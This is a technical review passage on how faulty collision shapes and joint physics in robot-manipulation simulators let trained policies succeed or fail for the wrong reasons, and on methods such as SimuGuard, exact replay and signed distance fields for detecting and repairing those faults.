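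The demonstrations don't fully show how well the policies worked. The team retrained the few policies that succeeded less than 30% of the time. A policy that succeeded exactly 30% of the time would need about 1,000 attempts to supply 300 successes, and the dataset would contain only the successes. ManiSkill also provides demonstrations only for training objects, which include 49 of its 70 drawers. The benchmark uses the other 21 drawers to score policies on unfamiliar objects, and these may have passed on the basis of a single trajectory.

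More trajectories do not help with an error that all of them contain. The policies that produced the demonstrations trained on the same collision shapes that the benchmark uses for scoring. If one of these policies learned to pull on a dent, all 300 of its demonstrations could include that behavior, and a new policy trained to imitate them would copy it. The new policy would also score well if the test objects had similar dents. Mu and colleagues had not yet tried any policies on a real robot, which could have exposed such a problem.

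### Changing only the collision shapes

The learnability test is more informative when it compares two versions of the same object. Wei and colleagues compared CoACD with V-HACD this way. They loaded 25 cabinets with 49 drawers into SAPIEN, once with each program's collision shapes, and trained SAC policies to open every drawer, with one million steps per run. Because reinforcement learning sometimes fails, they counted a drawer as opened if the robot opened it in any of five runs.

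| Collision shapes | Drawers opened | Share |
|---|---|---|
| V-HACD | about 24 of 49 | 49% |
| CoACD | about 39 of 49 | 80% |

The difference of 15 drawers is too large to put down to luck in training. Wei and colleagues observed that it arose because V-HACD had filled the holes in the handles, so the gripper easily slipped off. With CoACD's shapes, the robot could put a finger behind the handle and hold it without relying on friction.

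The allowance of five runs makes this a lenient test. If training on a particular drawer works with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, the drawer passes with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵

A drawer on which only 30% of runs succeed therefore passes 83% of the time. This helps prevent false alarms, but it also hides the difference between drawers that are easy to learn and those that are barely possible to learn.

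With V-HACD's shapes, the robot could still open about half of the drawers. Some of these drawers probably had filled handles too, and the robot may have opened them by pinching the handle or pulling the edge of the drawer. A pass-or-fail test of each drawer would have accepted these shapes, although the robot could no longer use the handles normally. The fault shows up only when results are compared across many drawers.

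It is also unclear why about ten drawers stayed shut with CoACD's shapes. The drawers may have had other faults, or training may have been too short. ManiSkill's training set also has 25 cabinets with 49 drawers, and Mu and colleagues obtained a working policy for each drawer, with twice as many training steps and with adjusted objects. If these are the same cabinets, policies might have opened some of the remaining ten with longer training.

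### Changing the physical properties

*Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (Pham, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Pennsylvania, turns the learnability test into a formal protocol. Pham compares four ways of assigning an object's physical properties, such as size, mass and hinge stiffness. Large collections of 3D objects usually omit most of these values, and poorly chosen values can make a lid fall shut or a drawer bounce.

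Three of the methods estimate the values with a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. Direct VLM queries the model once. VLM-IVW queries it 25 times and gives more weight to estimates for which the model outputs a lower uncertainty. Asset2Sim, the thesis's own method, combines the model's estimates with formulas for mass and inertia, then loads the object into a simulator and adjusts its joints until its parts no longer overlap. The fourth set of objects comes from GenSim2, whose developers chose the properties by hand. GenSim2 does not specify joint stiffness or damping, so Pham used the simulator's defaults.

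Each of the nine tasks used a different household object. In eight, the robot had to close or press something, and in the ninth it had to move the handle of a bag sideways. Pham trained policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, for 3,000 iterations on 4,096 parallel copies of the scene. Pham used the same training settings and form of reward for all four versions of an object. Pham also set the starting and target positions of the joints by hand, which prevented some failures that a bad starting position would have caused with the other three methods.

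The reward draws the gripper to the object, then pays for moving the joint:

joint reward = *w* × exp(−α*e*) if the gripper is within a distance δ of the object, and 0 otherwise

Here *e* is the remaining distance to the target, as a fraction of the joint's range, and *w* and α are constants. The condition on distance prevents the robot from earning this reward when a lid drifts shut while the arm is far away. But the robot would still earn it if the lid fell while the gripper hovered beside it. Pham therefore watched the trained policies run to make sure that the robot itself moved the joint and that no task started out already solved.

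| Task | Asset2Sim | VLM-IVW | Direct VLM | GenSim2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag, box, microwave, trash can (each) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Laptop, suitcase, toilet (each) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Stapler | 78% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Cabinet | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of nine tasks | 97.5% | 45.7% | 11.1% | 11.1% |

Policies trained on Asset2Sim's objects succeeded, so the tasks can be learned with this reward and training budget. The failures on the other versions are therefore probably related to those versions' physical properties. The experiment does not distinguish a hinge that the robot cannot move at all from a stiffer hinge that is usable but needs longer training.

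Almost all the results are 0% or 100%, so the averages mostly reflect how many tasks worked. The 11.1% for Direct VLM and GenSim2 comes entirely from the cabinet. The stapler's scores would fit seven and one successes in nine test runs, which suggests that there were few test runs. Pham gives one figure per task and method, with no range across repeated training runs. A single unlucky training run could therefore lower a method's average by up to 11 points, which is too little to explain the gap between 97.5% and 45.7%.

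The percentages also depend on each object's own joint limits. To choose the best version of a policy during training, Pham uses the score

score = 1 − (remaining distance to the target / starting distance to the target)

and limits it to between 0 and 1. The distances are fractions of the range in the object's file. Suppose a drawer should travel 400 mm, but a faulty file allows only 100 mm. A robot that pushes this drawer from fully open to fully closed gets a perfect score for a quarter of the movement. Pham warns for this reason that scores from different objects are not directly comparable.

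### Why a failure and a pass are not equally informative

When no policy succeeds, the object may have an error that blocks the task, as ManiSkill's stuck drawers did. But the same result can come from several other causes:

- **Search method.** For about 15 of ManiSkill2's 60 training faucets, a motion planner found no solution. The cross-entropy method then supplied the demonstrations for these faucets, so the planner had failed on a quarter of the objects even though the task was possible on all of them. Gu and colleagues also note that planners have difficulty with objects that move in many ways at once, such as a swivel chair, while the cross-entropy method depends on a well-designed reward.
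- **Training setup.** ManiSkill's success rate fell to zero when a single policy had to learn on 20 cabinets, although no drawer had become harder to open.
- **Chance.** Two training runs on the same object can end differently, which is why Mu and colleagues repeated some runs and Wei and colleagues allowed five.

More training runs can rule out bad luck but not a wrong reward, because every run uses the same reward. Trying a different search method or having a person control the robot provides a more independent check. Another useful test is to replace only the collision shape and train again, as Wei and colleagues did. If the robot repeatedly succeeds with the new shape and never with the old one, the old shape is probably at fault.

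*AffordCraft* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) eliminates some faults before training a policy. Its program takes a photograph, chooses a similar object with moving parts from a library, and loads it into a simulator. The object has to come to rest under gravity without overlapping parts, and its joints need valid limits. If the object fails, the program may rebuild its collision shape once before trying another object. This produced an acceptable object for 1,713 of 2,000 photographs.

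These checks do not cover which part the robot has to move. The program produced an object ready for the intended task from only 53.5% of a sample of 200 photographs. Yang and colleagues then trained policies on scripted demonstrations with some of their objects, and the policies completed tasks from starting states that were not in the training data. If training fails on an object that passed the earlier checks, a builder can at least rule out that the object falls over or flies apart by itself. A smooth drawer with a dent would pass both the physical checks and the training.

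The table compares errors that block a robot's usual method with errors that make the task easier:

| Error in the object | Training finds a policy | Training finds no policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Blocks the usual method** | The robot has found another method or works around the error, and the object passes | The failure prompts someone to look for the error |
| **Makes the task easier** | The robot may depend on the error, and the object passes | Something else has gone wrong, and the error may stay hidden |

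Only one of the four outcomes leads directly to the error. For example, suppose a benchmark has 100 drawers, of which 10 are stuck, 10 have a dent that helps the robot, and 80 are sound. Training succeeds on 1 of the stuck drawers, all 10 of the dented ones and 72 of the sound ones. Of the 17 drawers that fail, 9 are stuck, so a drawer that fails is about five times as likely to be stuck as one picked at random. Of the 83 that pass, 10 have dents, or 12%, which is only slightly more than the original 10%, because dents make it easier to pass.

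In general, by Bayes' rule,

P(helpful error | pass) / P(helpful error) = P(pass | helpful error) / P(pass)

If an object with the error is more likely to pass than the average object, the right-hand side is greater than 1. A pass then raises the probability that the object has the error, however many objects the builder tests. Training for longer does not help either, because it gives the robot more chances to discover the error.

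The experiments on sliding in Habitat show that comparing success rates can be misleading. Monaci and colleagues' small network did far better when it trained and ran with sliding than without it, so a builder who judged the two simulators only by how well a policy could be learned in them would have chosen the one with unrealistic collisions.

### A cabinet that passed in all four versions

Pham's cabinet is a real example of faulty objects passing this test. The robot had to push a drawer shut, and the trained policies succeeded 100% of the time with all four versions of the cabinet. However, Pham reports that the drawer moved unrealistically in every version except Asset2Sim's. The faults are visible in recordings of a policy that had not trained on these objects. With GenSim2's properties, the drawer resisted and the robot could not close it fully. With the properties from VLM-IVW and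 Direct VLM, the robot could close the drawer, but the drawer then oscillated.

Pham attributes the oscillation to excessive restoring forces or badly chosen damping. A simulated joint can act like a spring that pulls the drawer towards a rest position. Suppose a 2 kg drawer has a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and a rest position 100 mm from closed. Holding it shut takes

200 × 0.1 = 20 newtons

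If the robot lets go, the drawer comes back out, whereas an ordinary office drawer would stay where the robot left it. With a damping of 4 newton-seconds per metre, this drawer overshoots its rest position by about 73 mm and moves back and forth with a period of about 0.6 seconds.

The trained policies dealt with such faults by applying force repeatedly. This is enough for a high score, because the score depends on joint positions, not on whether the drawer stays shut after the robot lets go. In the example, a robot that kept pushing with at least 20 newtons would pass. ManiSkill's success check is stricter in one respect, since the drawer must stay still for a while, but a robot could meet that condition by holding on.

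Pham describes this as agents exploiting artifacts of the simulator, but it is closer to compensation in the sense used in the previous section. The spring makes the drawer harder to close, and a policy that has learned to keep pushing would probably also close a drawer without a spring. The 100% success rate is therefore not necessarily inflated, but it does not show that three of the four drawers were faulty.

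The cabinet's fault is in the dynamics of its joint, not in its collision shape. But a collision error can pass the test in the same way, as when a policy learns to open the rubbing drawer described earlier by pulling harder. ManiSkill's procedure would detect the overlap only if the drawer were stuck so firmly that the search found no way to open it.

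## Detecting successes and failures that the simulator caused

A policy can learn to open a faulty drawer, so its success does not show that the drawer is free of faults. Researchers can look for faults by examining the object without a robot, judging how the robot behaves, or recording every physics step. One example for comparing these methods is a policy that braces a fingertip against a dent in the drawer front's collision shape and drags the drawer open. The drawer ends up fully open, nothing flies away, and the camera images show no dent.

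### Checking the object without a robot

The quickest check loads an object into the simulator and adds up the overlaps that the engine reports. Pham defines the total for a set of joint positions *q* as

Φ(*q*) = Σ max(0, −*s*(*p*))

The sum covers every contact point *p*, and *s*(*p*) is the signed distance there, which is negative when the shapes overlap. If a drawer overlaps its cabinet by 2 mm at four contact points on each side, Φ is 16 mm. Φ grows with both the number of contact points and their depth, so a drawer made of more convex pieces can have a higher Φ even if the overlap is no deeper. Φ also leaves out any overlap that the engine's filtering rules exclude, such as the one between a loose cabinet and its drawers in MuJoCo.

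Pham's other two checks leave the object untouched while the simulation runs. The object fails the drift test if, after settling, it moves by more than 1 mm or turns by more than 0.01 radians (0.6 degrees). It fails the oscillation test if any joint reverses direction at least three times and swings through more than about 0.05 radians (3 degrees).

These tests find unstable objects but reveal little about how an object responds to a robot. For the same nine objects, the table sets them beside the success of Pham's trained policies:

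| Version of the objects | Passed drift test | Passed oscillation test | Policy success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset2Sim | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 97.5% |
| GenSim2 | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 11.1% |
| VLM-IVW | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 45.7% |
| Direct VLM | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 11.1% |

GenSim2's nine objects passed 17 of 18 tests, two per object, but policies learned to operate only one of the objects. A hinge that is far too stiff passes both tests because it stays still when nothing touches it.

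An object can also stay still while its parts overlap. Only the toilet and the stapler had any overlap. For Asset2Sim's versions of these two, Φ averaged 12.8 mm with a standard deviation of 18.1 mm, which is consistent with about 26 mm for one object and zero for the other. Both passed the drift and oscillation tests.

A drawer that works properly but has a dent in the front of its collision shape would pass all three checks. Comparing the collision shape with the visual mesh, as Xu and colleagues do, can reveal the dent if the comparison reports the largest distances as well as the average. *RoboPSer* (2026), a paper on a robot hand that spins pens, reports such distances for the hand. On the finger links near the knuckles, 95% of the sampled distances were below 3.07 mm, but the largest was 7.66 mm. On the soft fingertips, the largest was 0.67 mm. But these distances do not show which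 errors a policy will exploit. A 2 mm dent beside a drawer handle may matter more than a 7 mm error on a part of the hand that never touches anything.

### Sorting successes by how the robot achieved them

A benchmark can also check how the robot reached a success. *ManiSkill-HAB* (Shukla, Tao and Su, 2024), a benchmark of household tasks, records a list of events as the robot picks up an object. The list includes each contact, grasp, drop and success, and when the forces on the robot, added up over all steps, pass 5,000 newtons. An episode counts as a "straightforward success" if its list is exactly contact, grasp, success. Other categories cover episodes in which the robot drops the object before succeeding, or succeeds and then drops it or exceeds the force limit.

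These categories can considerably change how successful a policy appears. For one household object, the policy succeeded at some point in 81.7% of episodes, but only 48.6% of all episodes were straightforward successes. In another 28.8%, the robot exceeded the force limit after it had succeeded.

For placing, the rules distinguish releasing the object within 15 cm of its goal from dropping it from further away. Shukla and colleagues trained new policies to each imitate only one kind of success. Filtering the demonstrations this way reduced unwanted drops but did not eliminate them. The policy trained only on careful placements still dropped the object about once for every three placements.

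Their rule for drawers would not detect a robot that used the dent. It counts an episode as an "open success" if the drawer reaches 90% of its range, the arm returns to its resting position, and the force summed over all steps stays below 10,000 newtons. The program records contact between the gripper and the furniture, but not where the gripper touched it. A robot that pressed on the dent with 50 newtons for 100 steps of a 200-step episode would add only 5,000 newtons to the total, so the episode would still count as a success.

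A stricter rule could require contact with the handle, but it would miss a dent in the handle itself. The rule also works only if the collision shape has a handle. Shukla and colleagues adapted scenes from an earlier benchmark in which the kitchen drawers and fridge had handles in the visual mesh but not in the collision shape. The earlier benchmark did not need collision handles because it automatically attached the nearest object within 15 cm to the gripper. Shukla and colleagues added them.

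### Human and machine judges

People can recognise unrealistic motion without a rule for each kind. Pham had five people score each object from 0 to 10 without knowing which method had produced it. They first checked its size and starting position, then watched it for about five seconds, then steered a robot to push the object and move its joints for a minute or two.

Pham also had two vision-language models, Gemini 3.0 and Qwen3-VL, score videos of a robot policy handling the objects on a scale from 0 to 5, with a video of the real task for comparison. The models had to look for faults such as parts that moved before the robot touched them, sudden jumps at contact, and rigid parts that bent.

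| Version of the objects | People (0–10) | Gemini 3.0 (0–5) | Qwen3-VL (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset2Sim | 7.04 | 2.50 | 2.96 |
| VLM-IVW | 3.98 | 1.65 | 2.43 |
| Direct VLM | 2.82 | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| GenSim2 | 2.18 | 1.71 | 1.39 |

Asset2Sim ranked first in all three columns. Qwen3-VL ranked the other versions in the same order as people did, but Gemini put VLM-IVW last instead of second. Gemini's last two scores differ by only 0.06, with a standard error of 0.19 each, so their order is uncertain. Gemini also separated the versions much less clearly than people did. It gave Direct VLM the second-highest score, although the robot policy in the videos never completed a task with that version's objects.

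A judge might notice the dent if the video showed a fingertip dragging a drawer by its smooth front. But the policy in Pham's videos had not trained on these objects, so it had not learned to use the dent. A person steering the robot for two minutes would find it only by chance. To catch this kind of exploit, a judge has to watch the policy that trained on the drawer.

### Policies trained on real robots

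A policy trained only on data from real robots can't have learned the simulator's faults. If it succeeds with a real object and fails with the simulated copy, the copy may be wrong. Pham tested three policies trained on DROID, a large collection of real robot demonstrations. Each task had five trials in simulation and five on a real robot, and there were 11 tasks. The table gives the policies' results with Asset2Sim's objects. The last column is a standard 95% interval for a correlation across 11 tasks.

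| Policy | Success, real | Success, simulated | Sim-to-real correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 67.3% | 32.7% | 0.52 | −0.12 to 0.85 |
| π0.5 | 67.3% | 45.5% | 0.68 | 0.14 to 0.91 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 32.7% | 20.0% | 0.34 | −0.33 to 0.78 |

None of the other versions had a correlation above 0.40. For Direct VLM, two of the three correlations are undefined because π0 and π0.5 failed every simulated trial. Asset2Sim did better for all three policies, but only one of its intervals excludes zero. With five trials per task, one lucky success raises a task's success rate by 20 percentage points.

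This method is more useful for errors that block a task. A policy trained to put a finger through a handle will fail if the collision shape fills the opening, although it may also fail because the simulated images differ from its training images. The method is less useful for the dent, because a policy trained on real drawers would probably use the handle and succeed. The simulated drawer would then seem accurate, even if another policy had learned to depend on the dent.

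### Recording every physics step

Some errors, such as the false contact that threw a can out of its basket, happen too fast for a judge or a camera to catch. Zhou and colleagues found that contact with SimuGuard, a tool that runs inside a benchmark's own evaluation program and records the objects, contacts and motor commands at every step. In a check of 59 moving objects, the recording did not change their paths. On RoboTwin's simulator, it adds 7.5 to 11.6 ms of computing time to each step.

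SimuGuard then searches for contact artifacts in three stages:

1. **Sudden motion at a contact.** The object has touched something within the last 40 ms, moves faster than 0.5 m/s, and has changed velocity by at least 0.35 m/s in a single 4 ms step. Within 240 ms it must also travel at least 4 cm, and either fly freely for 16 ms or collide violently with its container.
2. **Gravity.** SimuGuard compares the object's top speed over the next 0.1 seconds with √(2*gh*), the speed it would gain by falling through the height *h* that it dropped. It keeps the event only if the top speed is more than 1.5 times as high.
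3. **Motion passed on by the robot.** If the robot shoves a basket across the floor, the bread inside moves too. SimuGuard discards the event if the object moves less than 1.5 times as fast as the fastest body that was touching both it and the robot.

A bottle that falls 20 cm reaches about 2 m/s, so the second stage would keep it flagged only if it exceeded 3 m/s. On a task where the robot drops bottles into a bin, this stage correctly removed all 20 events that the first stage had flagged. In 60 episodes of six other tasks, it raised the detector's agreement with human reviewers from 39 episodes to 58.

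This detector would miss the dent, because a drawer that speeds up evenly to 0.4 m/s over half a second gains 0.0032 m/s per step, about a hundredth of the threshold. Lowering the threshold would not help, because a drawer pulled by its handle moves in the same way.

A monitor could instead compare the direction of each contact force with the visual mesh at that point. If a finger presses on a 30-degree slope where the visual mesh is flat, the collision shape must differ there. This would also flag harmless bumps and seams, so someone would still have to test whether the policy's success depends on them. SimuGuard would need to store more data for this check because it combines all contacts between the same two bodies into one record.

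### Replaying an episode with one setting changed

Even a real artifact may not have decided the outcome, since a robot can fail for another reason in the same episode. Zhou and colleagues test this by rebuilding the starting scene and replaying the recorded motor commands from the first step. A replay that starts from a saved moment in the middle is not exact, because PhysX cannot restore its stored contact data. Once objects touch in such a replay, their paths differ from the recording by millimetres to centimetres.

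A replay from the start must also restore some data outside the physics. RoboTwin's success check uses the gripper opening that the policy commanded. Replays gave the recorded result in 7 of 12 cases without this value and in all 12 with it. LIBERO's software changes the values from which the contact solver starts its search for forces. All 400 replays that restored these values matched the recordings exactly, compared with none of the 33 that left them out.

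With exact replay, researchers can change one setting and attribute any difference to that change. But the change may affect the robot's grasp as well as the artifact. LingBot-VA failed 23 times on the can task, 21 of them with an artifact. When Zhou and colleagues limited the separation speed to 1 m/s from the first step, 19 of these 21 failures became successes, as did both failures without an artifact. Making the can ten times heavier also turned those two into successes. Two episodes are a small sample, but they show that a success after such a change does not prove that an artifact caused the original failure.

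The researchers therefore switch the setting 0.1 seconds before the first artifact, so that everything up to that moment is identical to the recording:

| Setting changed | Failures that became successes | Median top speed of the can |
|---|---|---|
| Separation speed at most 1 m/s | 18 of 21 | 1.39 m/s |
| Can ten times heavier | 14 of 21 | 3.72 m/s |
| More solver iterations | 12 of 21 | 11.20 m/s |

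As a control, they applied a shorter version of the speed limit, which affects one object for a fraction of a second, to 133 episodes without an artifact. None of the outcomes changed.

These reruns use the old commands, so they do not show how the policy would have reacted to the new motion. If the policy takes over instead, the outcome can change by chance. In a separate test, LingBot-VA took control one second before the artifact in each of the 21 failures, with no change to the physics. It succeeded in 10 of the 21 attempts because it took slightly different actions and often avoided the artifact.

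### How reliable the flags are

On the can task, SimuGuard's flags were nearly always right. Five robotics engineers reviewed 60 short clips without knowing which ones it had flagged. They judged the motion physically implausible in 37 of the 40 flagged clips and in none of the 20 unflagged clips. Zhou and colleagues had deliberately chosen difficult unflagged clips, such as ones in which an object moved fast.

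The detector did much worse on other benchmarks with the same thresholds. One of the researchers reviewed 100 flagged and 100 unflagged episodes from each of RoboLab and RoboDojo. Weighted by how common each type of flag was, only 26% of RoboLab's flagged episodes and 30% of RoboDojo's had a real artifact. In RoboLab, many false flags came from a shelf rack sliding on the table or from fruit that started slightly inside its plate. Of the 39 such flags checked, only 1 was real.

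The reported overlap depth helps distinguish real artifacts from false flags. In RoboDojo, 24 of 38 checked flags with an overlap of at least 3 mm were real, compared with 8 of 62 with a shallower overlap. Keeping only flags of at least 3 mm would raise the share of real artifacts from 30% to 65%, but lose 29% of the real artifacts.

The reviewer found only one artifact among the 200 unflagged episodes, the remote control that stuck to a gripper. Zhou and colleagues' estimate that SimuGuard finds 84% of RoboLab's artifacts depends heavily on that one episode.

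A much simpler rule, based only on an object's top speed, selects episodes almost as well as SimuGuard. When each method flagged 15.9% of RoboLab's episodes, 20% of the speed rule's flags were real artifacts, compared with 26% of SimuGuard's. After the researchers tuned its threshold, the speed rule scored slightly higher on F1 (41 against 39), a measure that combines the share of flags that are real with the share of real artifacts found. However, they tuned and scored the rule on the same reviewed episodes, which favours it. SimuGuard's greater advantage is its exact replay, which lets a person investigate what caused a flagged event.

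### Running the policy with another shape or engine

The most direct way to check whether a policy exploits a dent in the drawer's collision shape is to remove the dent and run the policy again. A researcher would replace the shape with a finer one and leave the drawer's mass, friction and joint unchanged. If success falls from 98% to 10%, the policy probably depended on the old shape. The researcher would also run a policy that never trained on the dent as a control, because the new shape may make the task harder for every policy.

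Changing the physics engine mainly exposes errors in collision detection or the contact solver. It is not enough by itself, because the new engine may load the same convex pieces and reproduce the dent.

Changing an object's collision shape can also expose such errors. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the triangle mesh of RoboDojo's tube rack with convex pieces, the false contact that had thrown a tube disappeared, as it had when the simulation ran on the CPU.

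The policy has to run again on the new shape, with new observations. Replaying recorded commands can fail after even a small change in contact, because the differences add up. Zhou and colleagues replayed LingBot-VA's recorded commands in a version of PhysX with the false contact repaired. Of 197 successful episodes in which SimuGuard had flagged nothing, 27 failed on replay. A researcher could mistake these 27 for successes that had depended on the fault.

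However, fresh runs vary by chance. LingBot-VA attempted 675 of RoboTwin's starting scenes twice, with no deliberate change to the physics, and the outcome differed in 46 (7%), so a single reversed result is weak evidence that a change in the physics caused it. Detecting a fall in success rate from 90% to 80% with reasonable confidence takes about 200 episodes with each collision shape, although a fall from 98% to 10% would be obvious after about ten.

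Several manipulation studies come close to running this test. Wei and colleagues trained new policies for each set of collision shapes, so their drawer experiment does not show whether a policy trained on the coarse shape depends on that shape's errors.

*Morphometric Imitation* (2026) compares where a robot hand touches an object with where a human hand does. The simulator's convex pieces lay up to a few millimetres outside the visual mesh, so the researchers scored the robot's grasps against both surfaces. The agreement score changed by at most 4.6 points out of 100, and only methods that were nearly tied changed rank. But the researchers did not simulate the motions again, so a grasp that relied on a false bump would still have counted as a success.

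*DexForge* (2026), which adapts human hand motions to robot hands, changes both the engine and the collision shapes. It plans motions in a simulator that represents objects as soft blobs, then replays the commands in MuJoCo with meshes. A replay succeeds if the object stays, on average, within 2 cm and 0.2 radians of its planned path. But before the replay, the researchers adjust the first simulator to match MuJoCo and plan the motion again. This makes success more likely, but it can remove the dependence on the first simulator that a test for exploits is meant to find.

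*Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026) takes a mug-grasping policy trained in PhysX and runs it in the Newton engine without retraining. The policy still grasped mugs well by the handle. However, the researchers scored a grasp only after both fingers had touched the handle, and a fixed procedure then steadied the grip and lifted the mug. The test therefore shows that the policy can approach and close on the handle in another engine, but it shows less about whether the policy's own way of holding the mug depends on PhysX.

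None of these four studies ran one trained policy on both a coarse and a fine version of the same object. The closest precedent is from Monaci and colleagues, who tested trained navigation agents with and without sliding along walls. They found that the agents depended on sliding, which the original success rates had not shown.

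## Repairing the geometry, the contact solver or the training

Once researchers have traced a failure or a suspicious success to the simulator, they can change the object's collision shape, how the engine handles contact, or how the policy learns. The repair has to match the fault, because changing the solver won't remove a dent from the collision shape of a drawer front, and PhysX can report a false contact even between two perfectly shaped pieces.

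### Better convex pieces

Decomposing an object by hand gives the most control over where the detail goes. In *Factory*, Narang, Storey and colleagues (2022) redesigned the collision shapes of the electrical connectors on a standard test board for robotic assembly, simplifying the outside of each connector but keeping the pins and holes that have to fit together. Some of the public source files also had faults, such as an RJ45 network plug that overlapped its own socket. Even a perfect decomposition would have reproduced that overlap. This work is slow, and the team prepared only 60 parts, whereas PartNet-Mobility has 2,346 objects.

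Lowering the threshold in a program such as CoACD takes less labour but creates more pieces, and doubling the pieces in two objects quadruples the pairs between them. The effect on speed can be small, because the broad phase discards most pairs. In the tabletop experiment by Wang and colleagues, 20 objects with 12 pieces each have up to 27,360 pairs of pieces from different objects, compared with 190 pairs of single hulls, but the time for one collision check differed by at most 0.08 milliseconds between the methods. The slowdown is greater when many pieces are close together, as with a nut on a bolt.

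More pieces also mean more junctions, which can cause new faults. When an object slides across the junction between two pieces, the engine computes its contact with each piece separately and may push the object in the wrong direction. Narang and colleagues call the result snagging.

Small pieces also make the false contacts in PhysX 5.3.1 more likely, because its faulty test discards small triangles. Refining a basket wall to remove bumps may therefore lead to more thrown cans.

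### Predicting the pieces from an image

I2CD, the program by Wang and colleagues, skips the step of decomposing a mesh. It builds on Hunyuan3D-2, an existing AI model that turns an image into a mesh. Wang and colleagues kept the parts that convert the image into a numerical description of the shape, and replaced the part that outputs the mesh. The replacement outputs 12 pieces, each bounded by 12 flat planes. A point *x* belongs to a piece if it is on the inner side of every plane:

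**n***ₕ* · (*x* − *t*) + *dₕ* ≤ 0 for *h* = 1, …, 12

Here *t* is a point inside the piece, **n***ₕ* is the direction plane *h* faces, and *dₕ* sets the plane's distance from *t*. Any region defined this way is convex.

They trained the replacement on about 121,000 meshes, mainly by checking whether the pieces together covered the right points. A second training term uses the fact that two points can share a convex piece only if the straight line between them stays inside the object. This discourages the program from filling an area with stacks of thin slabs.

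I2CD takes 0.51 seconds per image, while eight alternatives that generate a mesh and then decompose it took 3.05 to 19.04 seconds. For the 20 objects on the table, I2CD took 11 seconds, compared with 328 seconds for the version with CoACD that the team tested on the robot. Much of the time saved comes from not generating a mesh. If the robot's simulated cameras also need a visual mesh, I2CD takes about 1.6 seconds and the fastest version with CoACD takes 7.8. A benchmark that already has its meshes and decomposes each one once would gain little from the speed.

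On 227 objects, I2CD's shapes shared an average of 65.7% of their combined volume with the reference shapes, compared with 62.8% for the best alternative. On the 127 scanned objects, the versions with CoACD or V-HACD beat I2CD more often than not but were less consistent, with 14% to 17% of their shapes scoring below 40%, compared with 5% of I2CD's. I2CD also misses some thin structures, which is a serious weakness for handles. Allowing 24 pieces instead of 6 lowered its score from 65.5% to 60.2%, because the program split thin objects into slivers.

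### Signed distance fields

A signed distance field does not divide an object into convex pieces, so it has no junctions for other objects to snag on. It gives the signed distance φ(*x*) at each point *x*, and the gradient ∇φ(*x*) points in the direction in which that distance grows fastest. At a point 2 mm inside an object, φ is −2 mm and the gradient points towards the nearest part of the surface, so the engine can get the penetration depth from φ and the direction of the push from ∇φ.

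Narang and colleagues made this fast enough for reinforcement learning in 2022, with nuts and bolts as their main test. Their program moves a point across each triangle of one mesh until it finds the place closest to the other object. This produces about 16,000 contacts for one small nut and bolt, which is too many for the solver, so the program groups contacts that push in similar directions and keeps those that are deepest or cover the most area. About 300 remain. One graphics processor could then simulate 1,024 nut-and-bolt pairs in real time. The best earlier general-purpose simulator had run one pair at a twentieth of real time.

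Smaller grid cells improve accuracy, but halving their width multiplies the memory by eight. A full grid of 256 cells in each direction holds 16.8 million numbers, or about 67 megabytes at four bytes each. Newton's manual suggests 64 cells along the longest side where precision is unimportant. On the 600 mm drawer in the earlier examples, each cell would then be 9.4 mm wide, only a little narrower than the handle's 12 mm bar, compared with 2.3 mm for a grid of 256 cells. Users can also set the cell size in metres, so that a handle gets the same resolution on a drawer as on a wardrobe door.

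*TE-SDF* (Ji, Lee and Lee, 2026) reduces the memory by dividing the space around an object into tetrahedra, which are small where the surface is detailed and large elsewhere. Each tetrahedron stores a short list of the surface triangles that could be nearest to a point inside it. The program then calculates the distance to those triangles directly instead of interpolating between grid values. In assembly scenes with tight fits, this used a few tens of megabytes, and each collision check took a few milliseconds.

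Preparing poor meshes can take a lot of time or memory. When Wang and colleagues tried signed distance fields on their generated meshes, PhysX typically took 3.75 seconds to load an object, and 14% of the objects, mostly round fruit and balls, were still rolling slowly after ten seconds. In a trial of 20 objects, Genesis needed more than 180 gigabytes of memory or more than 15 minutes for 13 of them. Newton's manual recommends meshes without gaps, because the program can then distinguish the inside of an object from the outside more reliably.

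Signed distance fields are now part of mainstream training software. NVIDIA's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics* (2026) describes Newton 1.0 as a physics option for Isaac Lab, a widely used framework for robot learning. Skild AI, a robotics company, uses Newton with Isaac Lab to train policies that assemble racks of graphics processors. It builds the fields directly from the parts' design files, which avoids the decomposition step that can fill in a socket. NVIDIA gives no success rates for these policies.

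Narang and colleagues regard successful training as evidence that their simulator is robust, because learning agents tend to expose and exploit a simulator's inaccuracies. This evidence is weak, since a policy that exploited an inaccuracy would also train successfully. Their finding that simulated contact forces were similar to published real-world values is more convincing.

An accurate shape does not prevent overlaps either. Tang and colleagues trained peg-insertion policies in this same simulator and still found that parts sank into each other, because the time steps and the solver caused the overlap.

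### A smaller contact offset

In SAPIEN, each shape has a contact offset of 10 mm, so PhysX generates contacts between shapes up to 20 mm apart. The false contacts in the can task were typically between pieces 15 mm apart, which is within this range. With offsets of 1 mm, the range shrinks to 2 mm.

Zhou and colleagues replayed the 37 can episodes that contained an artifact, 21 failures and 16 successes, and reduced the offset of the can and basket 0.1 seconds before the first artifact:

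| Contact offset | Episodes that still had an artifact | Failures that became successes | Successes that remained successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 13 of 37 | 16 of 21 | 10 of 16 |
| 2 mm | 9 of 37 | 18 of 21 | 14 of 16 |
| 1 mm | 4 of 37 | 19 of 21 | 12 of 16 |
| 0.5 mm | 3 of 37 | 18 of 21 | 10 of 16 |

The repair worked less well for stacked bowls. With a 1 mm offset, 6 of 12 episodes still had an artifact, because the pieces of nested bowls are closer together than any usable offset.

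A small offset may also let fast objects overlap. In a 4 ms step, an object moving faster than 0.5 m/s travels more than 2 mm, so it can pass from outside the contact range to inside another object before PhysX generates a contact. The solver then has to remove the overlap.

### A cap on the separation speed

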